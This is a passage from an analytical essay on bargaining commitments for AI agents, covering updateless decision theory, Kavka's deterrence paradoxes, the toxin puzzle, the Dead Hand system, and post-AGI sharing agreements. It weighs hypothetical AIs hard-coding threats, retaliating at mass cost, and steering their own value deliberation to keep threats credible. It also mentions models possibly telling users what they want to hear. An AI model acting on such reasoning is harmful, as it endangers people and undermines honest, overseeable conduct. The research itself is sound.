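The third condition will often hold in bargaining. A rival can predict closed-minded Alice by knowing only that she dares, but to predict open-minded Alice it must also work out what might occur to her and how much weight she would give it. A rival that finds this too difficult may guess wrongly and crash into her.

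The agent must also weigh these conditions with the same limited awareness that made its first commitment risky. It does not yet know what it will discover, but it must judge how much it could lose by ignoring those discoveries.

### Soto's trade-off and Yudkowsky's objection

Soto argues that every commitment involves a sacrifice of this kind. Letting its later actions depend on a piece of information helps an agent wherever the information matters, but it also lets anyone who can predict or control that information steer the agent. The agent can prevent this by making its actions independent of the information, but then it can't use the information itself.

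Soto argues that a rival could still steer an agent that learns everything first and then decides which information to use, because that decision would depend on everything the agent had learned. If the decision did not depend on what the agent had learned, the learning would have made no difference.

Soto allows one exception. An agent that knew exactly where a fact would be useful could commit to using it there and ignoring it everywhere else. But agents seldom know this, because they have not conceived of many of the situations they will face. He therefore sees open-minded updatelessness as a way to choose which partial commitments to make, and does not think it removes the trade-off.

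Yudkowsky argues that updateless agents have no reason to fear information, because they react to it as their past selves would have wanted. He thinks information could harm such an agent only if someone punished it for learning, and that the punisher would lose by doing so. Soto replied that he was worried about letting actions depend on information, not about learning it.

Yudkowsky's account works well for an agent whose past self had considered every possibility. Alice's past self had no wishes about stubborn opponents because it had never thought of them. Applying the account to her requires working out what that self would have wanted if it had, and the open-minded agent's method is one way to do this. But an agent that uses this method can lose by making a discovery, while the opponent that caused the discovery gains. A closed-minded agent avoids that loss, but only by keeping to a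 plan it made before it had thought of stubborn opponents.

### Which starting point to judge from

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) gives a broader reason for agents that follow updateless decision theory (UDT) to revise their starting beliefs. In puzzles such as counterfactual mugging, the agent is told which probabilities to use. But a real agent has to learn what kind of world it is in, so it needs to start with a wide range of possibilities, some of them bizarre.

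His example is an agent that initially sees a 50% chance of ending up in Lizard World instead of on Earth. The lizards richly reward any agent whose policy is to act on everything it has learned, which includes refusing to pay when Omega asks for $100. The agent ends up on Earth but keeps refusing Omega for the sake of rewards in Lizard World, however much it learns about Earth.

One critic pointed out that a broad set of starting beliefs should also contain worlds that reward the opposite behaviour, so the effects might cancel out. Demski agreed that he had overstated the problem, but he still expected that in many situations such worlds would outweigh what the agent knew about its actual surroundings.

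Demski considers a rule called eventual learning, under which the agent judges its policies from an earlier state of knowledge that advances over time until it includes every fact. Suppose Omega returns every week to ask for another $100, citing the same coin toss. A standard updateless agent pays forever, while an agent that follows eventual learning eventually stops. Demski does not firmly endorse the rule, and it has an obvious drawback for a bargainer. Once the agent's state of knowledge has advanced past the moment when a rival defied its threat, the agent sees only the disadvantages of carrying the threat out, so a rival that expects the agent to delay long enough has little reason to fear the threat.

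He also suggests treating the two ways the coin could have landed as parties to a bargain. In his illustration, Omega makes five visits and the agent starts with $500. The agent chooses the number of payments that maximizes the product of its final wealth in the two cases. That number is two, which leaves the agent with $300 in the unlucky case and $20,500 in the lucky one. The agent keeps some of the benefit of its commitment while limiting its losses in the unlucky case.

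Demski considers the objection that an agent that updates would want to turn itself into one that doesn't. In 2024 he could answer that nobody had proved that updateless agents would keep their own decision theory either. That answer is somewhat weaker now, because in 2025 Demski and two colleagues sketched basic results of this kind for several versions of updateless decision theory.

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* also makes an argument that does not depend on such proofs. Suppose people build an updateless AI and want it to start from human beliefs, but they can't tell which of two descriptions of those beliefs is correct. The AI will be able to find out. If it gave both descriptions equal weight forever, the result might be catastrophic according to the correct one, so people would want it to learn which is correct and then use that one. Demski thinks people are in the same position,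 since they are still working out which starting beliefs they endorse. LessWrong's entry *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, last edited in May 2026, now applies the term to approaches that let some probabilities change without fully updating on the evidence.

### Open-mindedness about values

An agent that is still working out its starting beliefs may also be working out its values. Macé and colleagues ask whether agents should be open-minded about their values too, but do not settle the question.

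Suppose the answer is no. The deliberating AI revises its rule when it learns of a new kind of rival, but it always judges the rule by the mixture of values it started with. If it committed to holding out for half the system because the mixture favoured that, it keeps holding out after settling on the modest view. Rivals cannot weaken the rule by changing what the AI cares about. But the AI is now risking war for values it has rejected, and it would drop the rule if it could, so the rule lasts only if the AI has hard-coded it. The mixture also gives no weight to values the AI had not thought of when it committed. If the AI becomes convinced in the twentieth year that it ought to leave the star system untouched, its demand does not change.

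Suppose instead that the answer is yes. The AI now uses its settled values to work out what it should have committed to at the start. If it settles on the modest view, it drops its commitment to hold out for half and asks for a third. But it does not decide afresh at each encounter. It drops only the commitments it would not have made at the start with its settled values. If those values would have justified a threat at the start, the AI still carries out the threat when a rival defies it, even though doing so no longer gains it anything.

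Openness about values also lets rivals exploit the AI by arguing with it. A rival that persuades it of the modest view is certain to get two thirds of the system. If the AI had held out, the rival would have got at most half and faced a one-in-six chance of war. Alice can recognize her loss, because after her discovery she still prefers 0 to −1. The persuaded AI thinks it has gained, because it values its concession at 12 points and holding out at 10. Macé and colleagues measure exploitation by the agent's later standards, so their definition would not count this as exploitation. That is correct if the rival's arguments were good, but if the rival manipulated the AI, the definition gives the wrong answer, and no one could detect the mistake from the AI's own scores.

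The second of their three conditions applies here, but it needs care. An AI that expects to acquire preferences it does not now endorse has a reason to close its mind. But an AI deliberates about its values in order to reach preferences it does not yet hold. So before it knows its values, it has to separate the changes it would welcome from those it would regard as damage.

### Two meanings of being half sure

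In the discussion of his 2024 essay, Demski gave a numerical example of an updateless agent with unsettled values. An AI thinks it equally likely that rainbows matter or that puppies do. It will find out which, and can then fill the universe with either one. Filling it with rainbows is worth 100 if rainbows matter, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if puppies matter.

If each set of values counts only what happens in the world where it is correct, the AI does best by learning which set is correct and acting on it. This is worth 95 on average, compared with 50 for always making rainbows. But each set of values may also count what the AI would do in the world where the other set is correct. Always making rainbows is then worth 200 if rainbows matter and nothing if puppies do, an average of 100, while learning which set is correct and acting on it is still worth 95. An updateless AI therefore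 makes rainbows even after it learns that puppies matter.

A participant in the discussion of *Geometric UDT*, Demski's 2025 essay, distinguished two meanings of "half rainbows, half puppies". If the mixture is what the AI really prefers, it should make rainbows. If the mixture expresses the AI's uncertainty about its true values, the best outcome is for it to pursue whichever values are true. The deliberating AI has this second kind of uncertainty, which favours openness about values, provided that its deliberation tends to lead to the right ones.

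*Geometric UDT* proposes a way to keep some commitments without ignoring what the agent learns. The agent divides its starting beliefs into hypotheses and works out how well each would do if the agent just acted on what it learned. It then chooses the policy that maximizes the product of the hypotheses' gains over that outcome. In the puppies example, no policy benefits both hypotheses because every extra rainbow means fewer puppies, so the AI acts on what it has learned.

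The deliberating AI can gain from adopting a rule. Suppose that without one, its rival would commit first and leave it a quarter of the system, worth 9 points on either view on the kilogram scale. Compared with that, asking for a third gains 3 points on both views, while holding out for half gains 1 on the modest view and 6 on the expansive view. The product of the two gains is largest if the AI holds out with probability one quarter and otherwise asks for a third, which gains 2.5 on the modest view and 3.75 on the expansive view. As with the Nash solution, the AI does not need an exchange rate between the two views.

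An AI that settles on the modest view can agree that this rule was better than having none, by 11.5 points to 9. It can also see that always asking for a third would have given it 12. If the draw requires it to hold out, it will still wish it could break the rule.

### Committing to a procedure

An agent could try to avoid such regrets by committing to a procedure and settling the inputs later. A participant in the discussion of *The Commitment Races problem* proposed a commitment of this kind, in which the agent and any bargainer it meets use an agreed protocol to settle on a shared model of the world, then apply a solution concept such as Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky to it. The agent can keep learning in the meantime because the procedure will use whatever it comes to believe.

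Kokotajlo replied that this might be a reasonable commitment, but he had many questions about the details. He asked what the agent would do about other agents that were reasonable and cooperative but did not want to agree on a model of the world. Several commitments that had looked good to him had turned out to be dangerous, so he wanted a stronger reason to think this one was safe.

Alice's game shows why his question matters. Suppose she commits to settling every encounter by this procedure, under which the two drivers might toss a coin to decide who swerves. A stubborn opponent won't take part. If Alice swerves for opponents that refuse, normal ones will refuse too. If she dares, she crashes into the stubborn ones. She must again compare −1 with −10p. The procedure lets her use better beliefs with opponents that accept it, but she still needs a policy for the rest, and discovering a new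 type of opponent can upset that policy as before. The bargainers also have to agree on the solution concept. Kokotajlo's two AIs could go to war because they define bullying differently, even if they shared every other belief.

The participant then suggested adding a trusted "deliberation module" to generate and examine arguments. The agent would follow its protocol unless the other side gave reasons that convinced the module. Kokotajlo liked the idea, as long as the module was not "a coward or bully". The module should consider universal principles and the solutions that both sides would naturally settle on, and ignore which answer it currently believed would lead to the best outcome. A rival could win a concession by explaining an unfamiliar principle of fairness, but not by pointing out that the two would otherwise crash. This would block the trick that works on Alice, but the agent would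 crash into a stubborn opponent that had no principle to offer.

The same device could take later values as its input. The deliberating AI uses it this way when it commits to the Nash solution and fills in its values later. The AI then avoids risking a war for land it turns out not to want.

But values are harder to use as inputs than beliefs. Two bargainers can compare evidence about how much usable matter a star system contains, and the protocol succeeds if they reach the same estimate. They have no such evidence to compare about what the AI ought to want, and the protocol does not require them to want the same things. The rival also gets more of the system if the AI settles on the modest view, so it has a stake in the answer.

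The AI's settled values may also lead it to object to the procedure itself. Suppose the AI settles on the expansive view but also concludes that war is terrible in its own right, as much worse than getting nothing as getting a third of the system is better. If the AI counts this in the Nash calculation as a harm of failing to agree, its share falls from half to a third, because the Nash solution gives less to a party with more to lose from disagreement. The AI may decide that nobody should get a smaller share for minding war more, and it would then object to the Nash solution, the part of the rule it fixed before it knew its values.

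## Carrying out a threat that has already failed: nuclear deterrence and the toxin puzzle

A bargaining rule usually includes a threat. Once a rival has defied the threat, carrying it out only makes the agent worse off, as in Alice's case after Bob had stolen from her. Philosophers took up this problem during the Cold War, when governments hoped to prevent a nuclear attack by threatening to answer it in kind. Even an agent that knew its values and foresaw every possibility from the start can doubt, once its threat has failed, that it should carry it out.

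### Kavka's paradoxes of deterrence

Gregory Kavka's *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978) describes an agent that probably cannot prevent a terrible and unjust attack without intending to retaliate. The intention would very likely prevent the attack. Retaliation would harm a great many innocent people, though no more than the attack itself. If the attack came anyway, the agent would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

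Kavka draws three paradoxes from this case. It can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out, because intending to retaliate probably prevents a massacre, while retaliating would only add another. Yet a rational and morally good agent can't form the intention, because it knows it would have no good reason to retaliate. So a good agent may have a duty to corrupt itself by dulling its conscience until it could order the retaliation.

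Kavka argues that an intention can have effects of its own, whether or not anyone carries it out. When those effects are large enough, he argues, the widely held principle that it is always wrong to intend what one knows to be wrong fails. A government that could keep a secret might avoid forming such an intention by bluffing, but an AI whose rival can read its code would have to intend what it threatened.

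### The toxin puzzle

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) presents the problem without the war or the moral question. A billionaire offers someone a vial of toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay her $1 million if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A reliable brain scanner checks her intention at midnight and, if she has it, the money reaches her account the next morning. She is then free to pour the toxin away.

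She would happily suffer a day's illness for a million dollars. But by tomorrow afternoon she will either have the money or not, and drinking won't change which. She knows this tonight, so she expects not to drink, and it is hard to see how she can intend to do something she expects not to do. The contract also rules out Schelling's devices for binding oneself. She may not arrange a bet she would lose by not drinking, or hire a hypnotist to implant the intention. Kavka concludes that a person's intentions depend on her reasons for the act itself. The million dollars is a reason to intend to drink, but it gives her no reason to drink.

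In the toxin puzzle, the prize corresponds to the prevented attack in deterrence, and drinking the toxin corresponds to retaliating. But the woman would drink after her plan had succeeded, while a government would retaliate only after its plan had failed. Some accounts of rational planning treat the two cases alike, and others distinguish them for this reason.

### If the plan was rational, so is the act

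David Gauthier (1984), in *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality*, defended retaliation by arguing that an agent should judge a plan as a whole. If forming a conditional intention is best, even allowing for the chance of having to carry it out, then carrying it out is rational too.

Suppose the AI negotiating over the star system has settled on the expansive view, so that on the kilogram scale the whole system is worth 36 points and half is worth 18. As before, it gets a quarter, worth 9, if it makes no threat, and threatening to fight for half is worth 15 on average. Now suppose it makes the threat and the rival takes three quarters anyway. The AI can accept the remaining quarter, worth 9, or start a war that leaves it with nothing. On Gauthier's early view it should fight, because it knew the threat might fail and had already counted that risk in the 15-point average.

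Kavka and Gauthier agree that a rational agent can't adopt a plan while believing that one of its steps would be irrational. Gauthier infers that because the plan is rational, the step is too. Kavka could use the same premise to argue that the agent can't adopt the plan, because the step is irrational.

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) gives a reason to doubt Gauthier's inference from the rationality of adopting a disposition to the rationality of acting on it. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him thoroughly irrational for a while, so that threats no longer move him and the robber has nothing to gain by making them. Taking the drug is rational even though what he does under its influence is not. Gauthier had in mind an agent that follows its plan deliberately, so the drugged man is not a direct counterexample.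 Still, the case shows that an agent can have good reason to acquire a disposition without having good reason for each act it produces.

### Gauthier's revised test

Gauthier changed his mind in *Assure and Threaten* (1994). On his revised view, an agent should continue with a plan only if it can expect to do better by continuing than if it had never adopted the plan. The agent should ignore what it could gain by abandoning the plan now.

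The test separates promises from threats. Suppose the AI promises its rival half the system if the rival first dismantles its weapons. The rival does so, and the AI could now keep everything. Compare this with the threat that the rival ignored:

| | Carry out the plan | Abandon it now | Never have adopted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Promise to share, after the rival has disarmed** | 18 | 36 | 9 |
| **Threat to fight, after the rival has ignored it** | 0 | 9 | 9 |

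An agent that simply chooses the best option at the time compares the first two columns, so it breaks the promise and doesn't carry out the threat. Gauthier compares the first column with the last. The AI should share, because keeping the promise leaves it with 18 points instead of 9, but it should not fight, because fighting leaves it with nothing instead of 9. By the same comparison, the woman in the toxin puzzle should drink, because a million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither.

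An agent that keeps a promise still comes out ahead, because the other side has already provided what the promise was meant to obtain. But a threat falls due only when it has failed to obtain anything, and carrying it out leaves the agent even worse off.

The revised test also needs no exchange rate between different sets of values, which is an advantage for an agent that adopted its plan before settling its values. Suppose the AI made the promise while undecided and then settles on the modest view, on which anything above a third of the system is worth 12 points. Keeping the promise is then worth 12 points, and never having promised would have been worth 9. If the AI instead concludes that nobody should develop the system, sharing saves half of it from the rival, whereas without the promise the AI would have saved only a quarter. On all three sets of values, keeping the promise passes the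 revised test but would fail a test that required the promise to be the best possible plan.

The drawback is that the AI's threats stop working. A rival that knows the AI reasons this way expects it to accept a quarter, so the rival takes three quarters, and the AI averages 9 points instead of 15. The AI also finds it hard to resist coercion, because a resolution never to give in to unfair demands fails the test as soon as refusing means war. But two agents that each know the other uses the test can't blunder into war by making incompatible threats, and they can still trust each other in deals where one of them has to go first.

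Whether the AI should carry out a failed threat also depends on what counts as one plan. Suppose it makes the same threat to six rivals over six star systems, and five give way. If it fights the sixth, it ends with 90 points, against 54 had it never threatened anyone. The threat therefore passes as a single policy, and the AI should fight, but if each threat is a separate plan, the last one fails. A government could similarly count forty years of peace as a benefit of its nuclear threat and conclude that it would still be ahead after retaliating, though it is doubtful that anyone would be after a nuclear war.

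### Resolute choice and regret

In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), Edward McClennen defends a more general willingness to follow through. A sophisticated agent, in his terms, predicts what it will want later and adopts only plans it will then want to follow. A resolute agent adopts the plan that looks best from the start and follows that plan because it adopted it, even where it would choose differently if it were starting afresh.

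McClennen argues that the resolute agent does better by its own standards and doesn't have to pay for bets or locks to control its later self. Unlike the sophisticated woman, the resolute one gets the million dollars. He compares an agent's earlier and later selves to two people who can both gain by cooperating.

That comparison supports keeping the promise better than it supports carrying out the threat. When the AI shares the system, its later self has 18 points, twice what a sophisticated AI would have started with. If the threat fails, the later self has to give up 9 points it could have kept, for a chance that has already gone. The comparison is weaker still if the AI's values have changed in between, because the two selves then have different aims and the later one might not have accepted the terms.

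Michael Bratman (1998), in *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention*, rejects drinking the toxin but still wants to explain why people should sometimes stick to their plans. His example is a pianist who dines with a friend before each performance and plays badly after more than one glass of wine. Before dinner the pianist plans to drink only one glass, but when his friend offers a second, he temporarily prefers to drink it. Bratman thinks he should refuse, because at the end of the evening he will be glad if he kept to his plan and sorry if he didn't.

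The woman who drinks the toxin will regret it, because she will be ill and will know that she could have kept the money without drinking. On Bratman's condition she has no reason to follow through, and neither does an agent that would regret retaliating. But the condition also undermines the promise to share. An AI that cares only about kilograms would regret giving half the system to a rival that had already disarmed, so it would need some further reason to keep its word, such as caring about honesty.

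Under Bratman's condition, whether an agent should stick to a plan depends on how it will view that choice at the plan's end. This suggests that the deliberating AI's settled values should determine whether it keeps its rule. Suppose that in the tenth year of deliberation it becomes convinced that it should surrender the whole system, but expects to discover within a year that this is a mistake. It should keep its rule in the meantime, as the pianist should refuse the second glass. If it expects the conviction to last, the condition gives it no reason to keep the rule. The AI can apply this distinction only so far as it can predict what it will finally conclude.

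### Lewis on dispositions and doubt

David Lewis (1984), in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, rejects the assumption, shared by Kavka and Gauthier, that the disposition to retaliate and the act of retaliating must be judged alike. He holds that good people may have reason to make themselves disposed to retaliate, because the disposition prevents war, even though retaliating would be wrong.

On this view, the settled AI can approve of its earlier decision to threaten war and still refuse to fight. But if it remains free to refuse, and its rival knows how it reasons, the threat won't work. The AI would have to give itself a disposition that its later judgement couldn't override, which amounts to hard-coding the rule.

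Lewis doubted that nuclear deterrence required anyone to go so far. Whatever the leaders of a nuclear-armed country privately intend, an enemy can't rule out retaliation, and this doubt may be enough to deter an attack. If an attacker would gain 1 point from an unanswered attack and lose 99 from an answered one, attacking loses points on average whenever the chance of retaliation is above 1%.

A small suspicion that the AI might go to war would not protect its share of the star system. The rival also values every kilogram equally, so three quarters of the system is worth 27 points to it, half is worth 18, and war is worth 0. If the rival expects war with probability r, taking three quarters is worth 27(1 − r) on average, so settling for half is better only if r is above 1/3. Leaving it unclear whether it would fight helps a bargainer only when the rival has far more to lose than to gain.

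### Functional decision theory

Under causal decision theory, an agent should choose the act with the best effects and take as given whatever the act can't affect. So it should not drink the toxin, and it should keep the whole system and accept the rival's three quarters. In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares propose that an agent should instead choose as if it were fixing the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs, including in another mind's accurate model of the agent.

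If the billionaire's scanner works by modelling what the woman will decide tomorrow, then if she decides to drink, the scanner will have predicted it. She gets the million and drinks the toxin. Similarly, if rivals decide by modelling the AI, a procedure that fights when defied is worth 15 points on average and one that concedes is worth 9. The AI should then fight the occasional rival that refuses, much as updateless Alice carries out her threat against Bob. This conclusion depends on rivals actually modelling the AI. If the AI knew that its rival had never considered how the AI would respond, it should take the quarter.

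The main argument for the theory rests on the same objection Demski raised, that a decision theory is defective if it recommends switching to another, as causal decision theory often does. *Functional Decision Theory* names two causal decision theorists, Burgess and Joyce, who think instead that it can be rational to be inconsistent over time.

Schwarz disputes the standard of success behind this argument. In one version of Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor puts $1 million in a transparent box only if it expects the agent to leave behind another transparent box containing $1,000. An agent that sees both boxes full can take both or leave the $1,000. Agents that would leave it usually get $1 million, while those that would take it usually find only the $1,000. Schwarz thinks that taking both is rational anyway, because it always gets the agent $1,000 more than leaving the $1,000 would.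 In his view, the predictor rewards agents that choose irrationally. A failed threat raises the same disagreement. Agents that always retaliate may lose less on average because fewer rivals defy them, but any agent that has already been defied would do better not to retaliate.

### When settled values condemn retaliation

So far the AI has objected to fighting only because fighting would leave it worse off. It may also decide that the act is wrong. Suppose it threatened to kill a rival's population, and its deliberation leads it to care about those people.

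An AI that cares about the people its retaliation would kill might still retaliate. Suppose an attack would kill 100 million people and retaliation would kill another 100 million. Without a threat, the chance of attack is 10%, so the expected number of deaths is 10 million. If the AI threatens to retaliate and would carry out the threat, the chance of attack falls to 1% and the expected number of deaths to 2 million. An updateless agent that wants as few deaths as possible would make the threat, and after an attack it would kill 100 million people because that policy had looked best beforehand.

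An AI that thinks it must never kill innocent people, however many lives a policy of doing so would save, would refuse to retaliate. Updateless reasoning can't change its mind if the AI judges the original policy by its present values, because those values also forbid the policy. Gauthier's early argument can't change its mind either. Under that argument, retaliation is rational only if adopting the threat was rational, and the AI adopted the threat under a mixture of values it has since rejected.

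A rival can allow for this possibility in advance. In the star system, the rival gives way if it thinks the chance of war is above 1/3. If it is certain that the AI will fight unless the AI comes to regard fighting as forbidden, and it puts the chance of that change at 30%, it expects war with probability 70% and settles for half. If it puts the chance of that change at 70%, it expects war with probability 30% and takes three quarters. The AI's threat can therefore fail because the rival expects the AI to become more scrupulous.

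As in Kavka's third paradox, the AI may have reason to steer its deliberation away from any values that would forbid retaliation, so that its threat stays credible. If it succeeded, it would endorse the rule once its values were settled, and nothing else would be needed to make it comply. But it adopted the rule to protect its share of the system while it worked out what was worth doing with that share, and steering its deliberation to preserve the rule would spoil that inquiry.

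### The Soviet "Dead Hand"

An agent can take the decision away from its later self without changing its values. The Soviet Union tried something close to this with Perimeter, a system known in the West as the Dead Hand, which entered service in 1985. It was meant to make retaliation possible even if a first strike killed the leaders who would have had to order it.

David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009) describes the system in detail, drawing partly on interviews with Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on it. In a crisis, the leadership would switch the system on. It would then check for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, using seismic and other sensors, and for a loss of contact with the military command. If it found both, authority to launch would pass to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could send up command rockets, which would fly over the country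 and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles. In a test in November 1984, a command rocket triggered the launch of an intercontinental missile.

According to Hoffman, Soviet planners considered making Perimeter fully automatic but decided against it, so the people in the bunker still had to act. Yarynich told Hoffman that an officer there might well refuse, since with half the world already destroyed there would be no point in destroying the rest, and that he would not have launched the missiles himself. The Soviet Union had moved the decision from its leaders to a junior officer, who would face the question Kavka had asked.

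The evidence for this comes mainly from former officials and does not establish how the system works now. In 2011 Sergei Karakaev, the commander of Russia's Strategic Missile Forces, said that Perimeter still existed and was on duty. Russia has not published enough detail to show how much of the current system is automatic.

Perimeter was also weak as a deterrent because the Soviet government kept it secret, and a threat cannot deter an opponent who does not know about it. The American public learned of Perimeter only in 1993. A hard-coded response can, however, make the people who rely on it less hasty. Yarynich thought that if Soviet leaders knew retaliation would still be possible after their deaths, they could wait when a warning of attack might be false, instead of launching at once.

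An AI could go further than the Soviet planners and replace the officer with a simple program, or with an AI system built to enforce agreements. The program would retaliate even if retaliation was pointless, but it also couldn't detect that its sensors had failed or that its makers had come to think the threat monstrous.

### Whether reflection would lead to one answer

There are reasons to doubt that even a very capable agent would work out which of these views is right, or that its rivals could reach the same conclusion and so predict whether it would carry out a failed threat.

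Causal decision theory looks like the easiest case, because an agent that follows it often wants to change. According to *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), an agent that can modify itself will choose to follow whichever policy has the best causal consequences from the time of the modification. Suppose the AI modifies itself on Monday. If a rival reads its code on Tuesday, Monday's change affects what the rival finds, so the AI now has reason to fight if defied. If the rival copied the code on Sunday, nothing the AI did on Monday could affect the copy, so the AI concedes. Although the change is an improvement by the agent's own standards, it does not turn the agent into a functional decision theorist, who would treat an accurate copy the same way whichever day the rival made it.

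The modified agent has no reason to close the gap. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, a plan for research on conflict between AIs at the Center on Long-Term Risk, DiGiovanni states that attitudes to decision theory are not self-correcting, citing Cooper and colleagues. A funding proposal on Manifund for work by Emery Cooper, Caspar Oesterheld and Chi Nguyen explains why this could be so. An agent uses its present decision theory to judge possible changes to that theory, so an agent inclined towards causal reasoning will want its successors to reason causally, and agents with other theories will want successors that share theirs. Greater intelligence makes each agent better at applying its own theory but need not lead it to a different one. The proposal adds that early AI systems could pass their leanings on to people, most of whom have no firm views about decision theory.

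Each side in the dispute over the toxin can explain why the other's agents do well or badly, and neither thinks the explanation reveals an error. By contrast, an agent that sees a mistake in its arithmetic will usually want to correct it. Comparing winnings doesn't settle the dispute either. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) compares the average utility of causal decision theory with that of evidential decision theory, on which an agent chooses the act it would be most pleased to learn it had chosen. It finds that neither does better without further assumptions. Causal decision theory does at least as well if agents have correct models of their situation and the decision theory itself has no direct causal effect on their utility. The second condition fails in the toxin puzzle, where the billionaire pays the woman for how she is disposed to decide, and whenever a rival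 reads an agent's code before choosing what to demand.

An experiment with the language model Kimi K2.6 suggests that training can shift such attitudes by accident. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes training the model on prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. For each prompt, the experimenters sampled a group of answers, scored each against the others, and reinforced those that beat the group's average. A defector always scores at least as well as a cooperator against the same group, so training favoured defection even though the copies would all have done better by cooperating.

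None of the prompts mentioned decision theory. Yet after training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name causal decision theory when the experimenters asked it which theory was correct. On a separate set of 130 questions, 24 of its answers moved from agreeing only with evidential decision theory to agreeing only with causal decision theory, and 2 moved the other way.

The experimenters designed the training to make the effect easy to find, and they think developers are very unlikely to train a commercial model on such games. They also note that stronger models have so far been less favorable to causal decision theory. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each named functional decision theory as the correct theory in all 100 samples. This might be a sign of convergence, but one commenter suggested that the models were giving users who ask about such an obscure theory the answer those users probably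 want. Either way, a model's answer about the correct theory is weak evidence of whether it would fight a war when it had nothing left to gain from fighting.

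## Agreements to share the future, made before an AI race is decided

Like a failed threat, a promise can commit an agent to a sacrifice that no longer gains it anything. Suppose two powers racing to build advanced AI agree that the winner will share its gains with the loser. Once one of them has won, it has to give a large part of those gains to a rival that can no longer help or harm it.

*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), from the research organization Forethought, argues that agreements to share the future may be worth making early, even though the usual advice is to put off long-lasting decisions about advanced AI until people have had time to reflect. Some bargains are possible only while both sides are uncertain. A homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a policy against lightning before it strikes the house, but not afterwards. Forethought expects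 an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own improvement, to remove much of the uncertainty that makes these bargains possible.

### What each side gains by agreeing early

In Forethought's main example, the United States and China each control 10 units of resources. Without an agreement, one of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it can take almost everything. The winner will then control 10,000 units and the loser 1. Each side values r units at log₁₀ r, so going from 1 unit to 10 is worth as much to it as going from 1,000 to 10,000.

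On this scale, winning is worth 4 and losing is worth 0. At even odds, racing is worth 2 on average, the same as having 100 units for certain. Splitting the prize evenly gives each side 5,000 units for certain, fifty times as many.

Both sides can prefer the even split even when one of them is well ahead. If the United States would win with probability p, racing is worth 4p to it, and it prefers 5,000 certain units as long as

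$$4p \le \log_{10} 5000 \approx 3.70$$

This holds when p is at most about 0.925. China would win with probability 1 − p, so by the same calculation it prefers the split when p is at least 0.075. Forethought gives the range as roughly 8% to 92%. Outside it, the two could still agree on an uneven split, but they have less to gain as the odds become more lopsided:

| Chance that the US wins | Least the US would accept instead of racing | Least China would accept | Surplus left to divide |
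|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

The shrinking surplus is a reason not to wait. If the odds are even today and next year's news will give one side a 90% chance, the surplus will fall from 9,800 to 6,016 whichever side that is. Forethought proves that waiting never increases the expected surplus as long as neither side can predict which way the odds will move. The side that is ahead might want to hold out for better terms, but the other side can offer it a larger share to agree now, which leaves both better off than waiting would.

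This model leaves out any damage from the race itself, so both sides gain from sharing only because they dislike risk. A power that valued every unit equally would value racing at even odds at about 5,000 units, so it would gain nothing from an even split. With an 80% chance of winning, it would value racing at about 8,000 units, while a power with logarithmic values would value the same chance at 1,585 units.

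The AI negotiating over the star system doesn't yet know whether it will settle on its modest view or its expansive one. An agreement that suits it on the modest view could be a bad deal on the expansive one, no matter who would have won the race.

### The winner's promise

If the United States and China agree on an even split and the United States wins, it can keep the agreement and have 5,000 units or break it and have 10,000. On the logarithmic scale, if it breaks the agreement, the United States gains only 0.30 and China loses 3.70, but the United States doesn't take China's loss into account. Sanctions and reputational damage normally help hold treaties together, but, as Forethought points out, they mean little to a power that can take everything.

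This promise is harder to defend than the deliberating AI's promise to a rival that disarms first, because that rival had already given the AI something by the time the AI had to share. If the United States would have won anyway, it would have had 10,000 units without the agreement, so Gauthier's revised test gives it no reason to share. Like Wei Dai's paperclip maker, it has to give something up for a benefit that it would have received only if things had gone the other way. The test could favour sharing if the agreement had already benefited the winner, for instance by leading both sides to race more carefully.

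The same difficulty came up in an online debate about whether decision theory could end an arms race between AI companies. Under the proposal, two chief executives would slow their work down. Each would also resolve that, if they won, their superintelligent AI would serve a mixture of both executives' values. The winner's AI would give weight to the loser's values only to the extent that the loser would probably have done the same. Since a superintelligence could work out what the loser would have done, neither executive could gain by pretending to commit.

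One critic answered that an executive can slow down today but can't share the prize before winning it. A resolution to share would not bind the executive's later self or any successor who had taken power by then, and neither would have an incentive to share. The critic also doubted that the two executives would agree to equal terms. In the critic's model, nobody gets anything if both companies race, and a company that races alone wins 80% of the time. The slower company might accept its 20% chance as better than nothing, so each executive might try to be the one who refuses to slow down.

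The objection has force even if winners sometimes share, because the value of signing depends on how much it raises the odds that they will. In Forethought's example at even odds, a power that binds itself to an even split lowers its expected payoff by 0.15 on the logarithmic scale, since it wins half the time and then gives up 0.30. If this turned a rival that was certain to keep everything into one that was certain to share, the power would gain 1.85. The power therefore does better to bind itself if this raises the chance that the rival will share by more than about 8 percentage points. Forethought likewise says that both parties can accept some risk of an attractive deal falling apart. But a promise doesn't raise the chance of sharing if the winner's successors will ignore it.

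### A wager on the outcome of reflection

Forethought also proposes agreements about questions of value. For example, suppose Ava is strongly motivated to do good if moral realism is true, meaning roughly that there are moral facts that do not depend on anyone's opinion. If it is false, she has less use for resources. Ben's motivation is the same either way. So they agree that Ben will give Ava resources if extended reflection favours moral realism, and Ava will give Ben resources if reflection goes against it.

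Ava and Ben need someone to decide the question, and Forethought suggests a future AI model from a developer they both trust. They would agree in advance on the wording of the question, the date, and the tests of fairness and rigour that the model must pass. The model could then rule in favour of either of them or declare the wager void.

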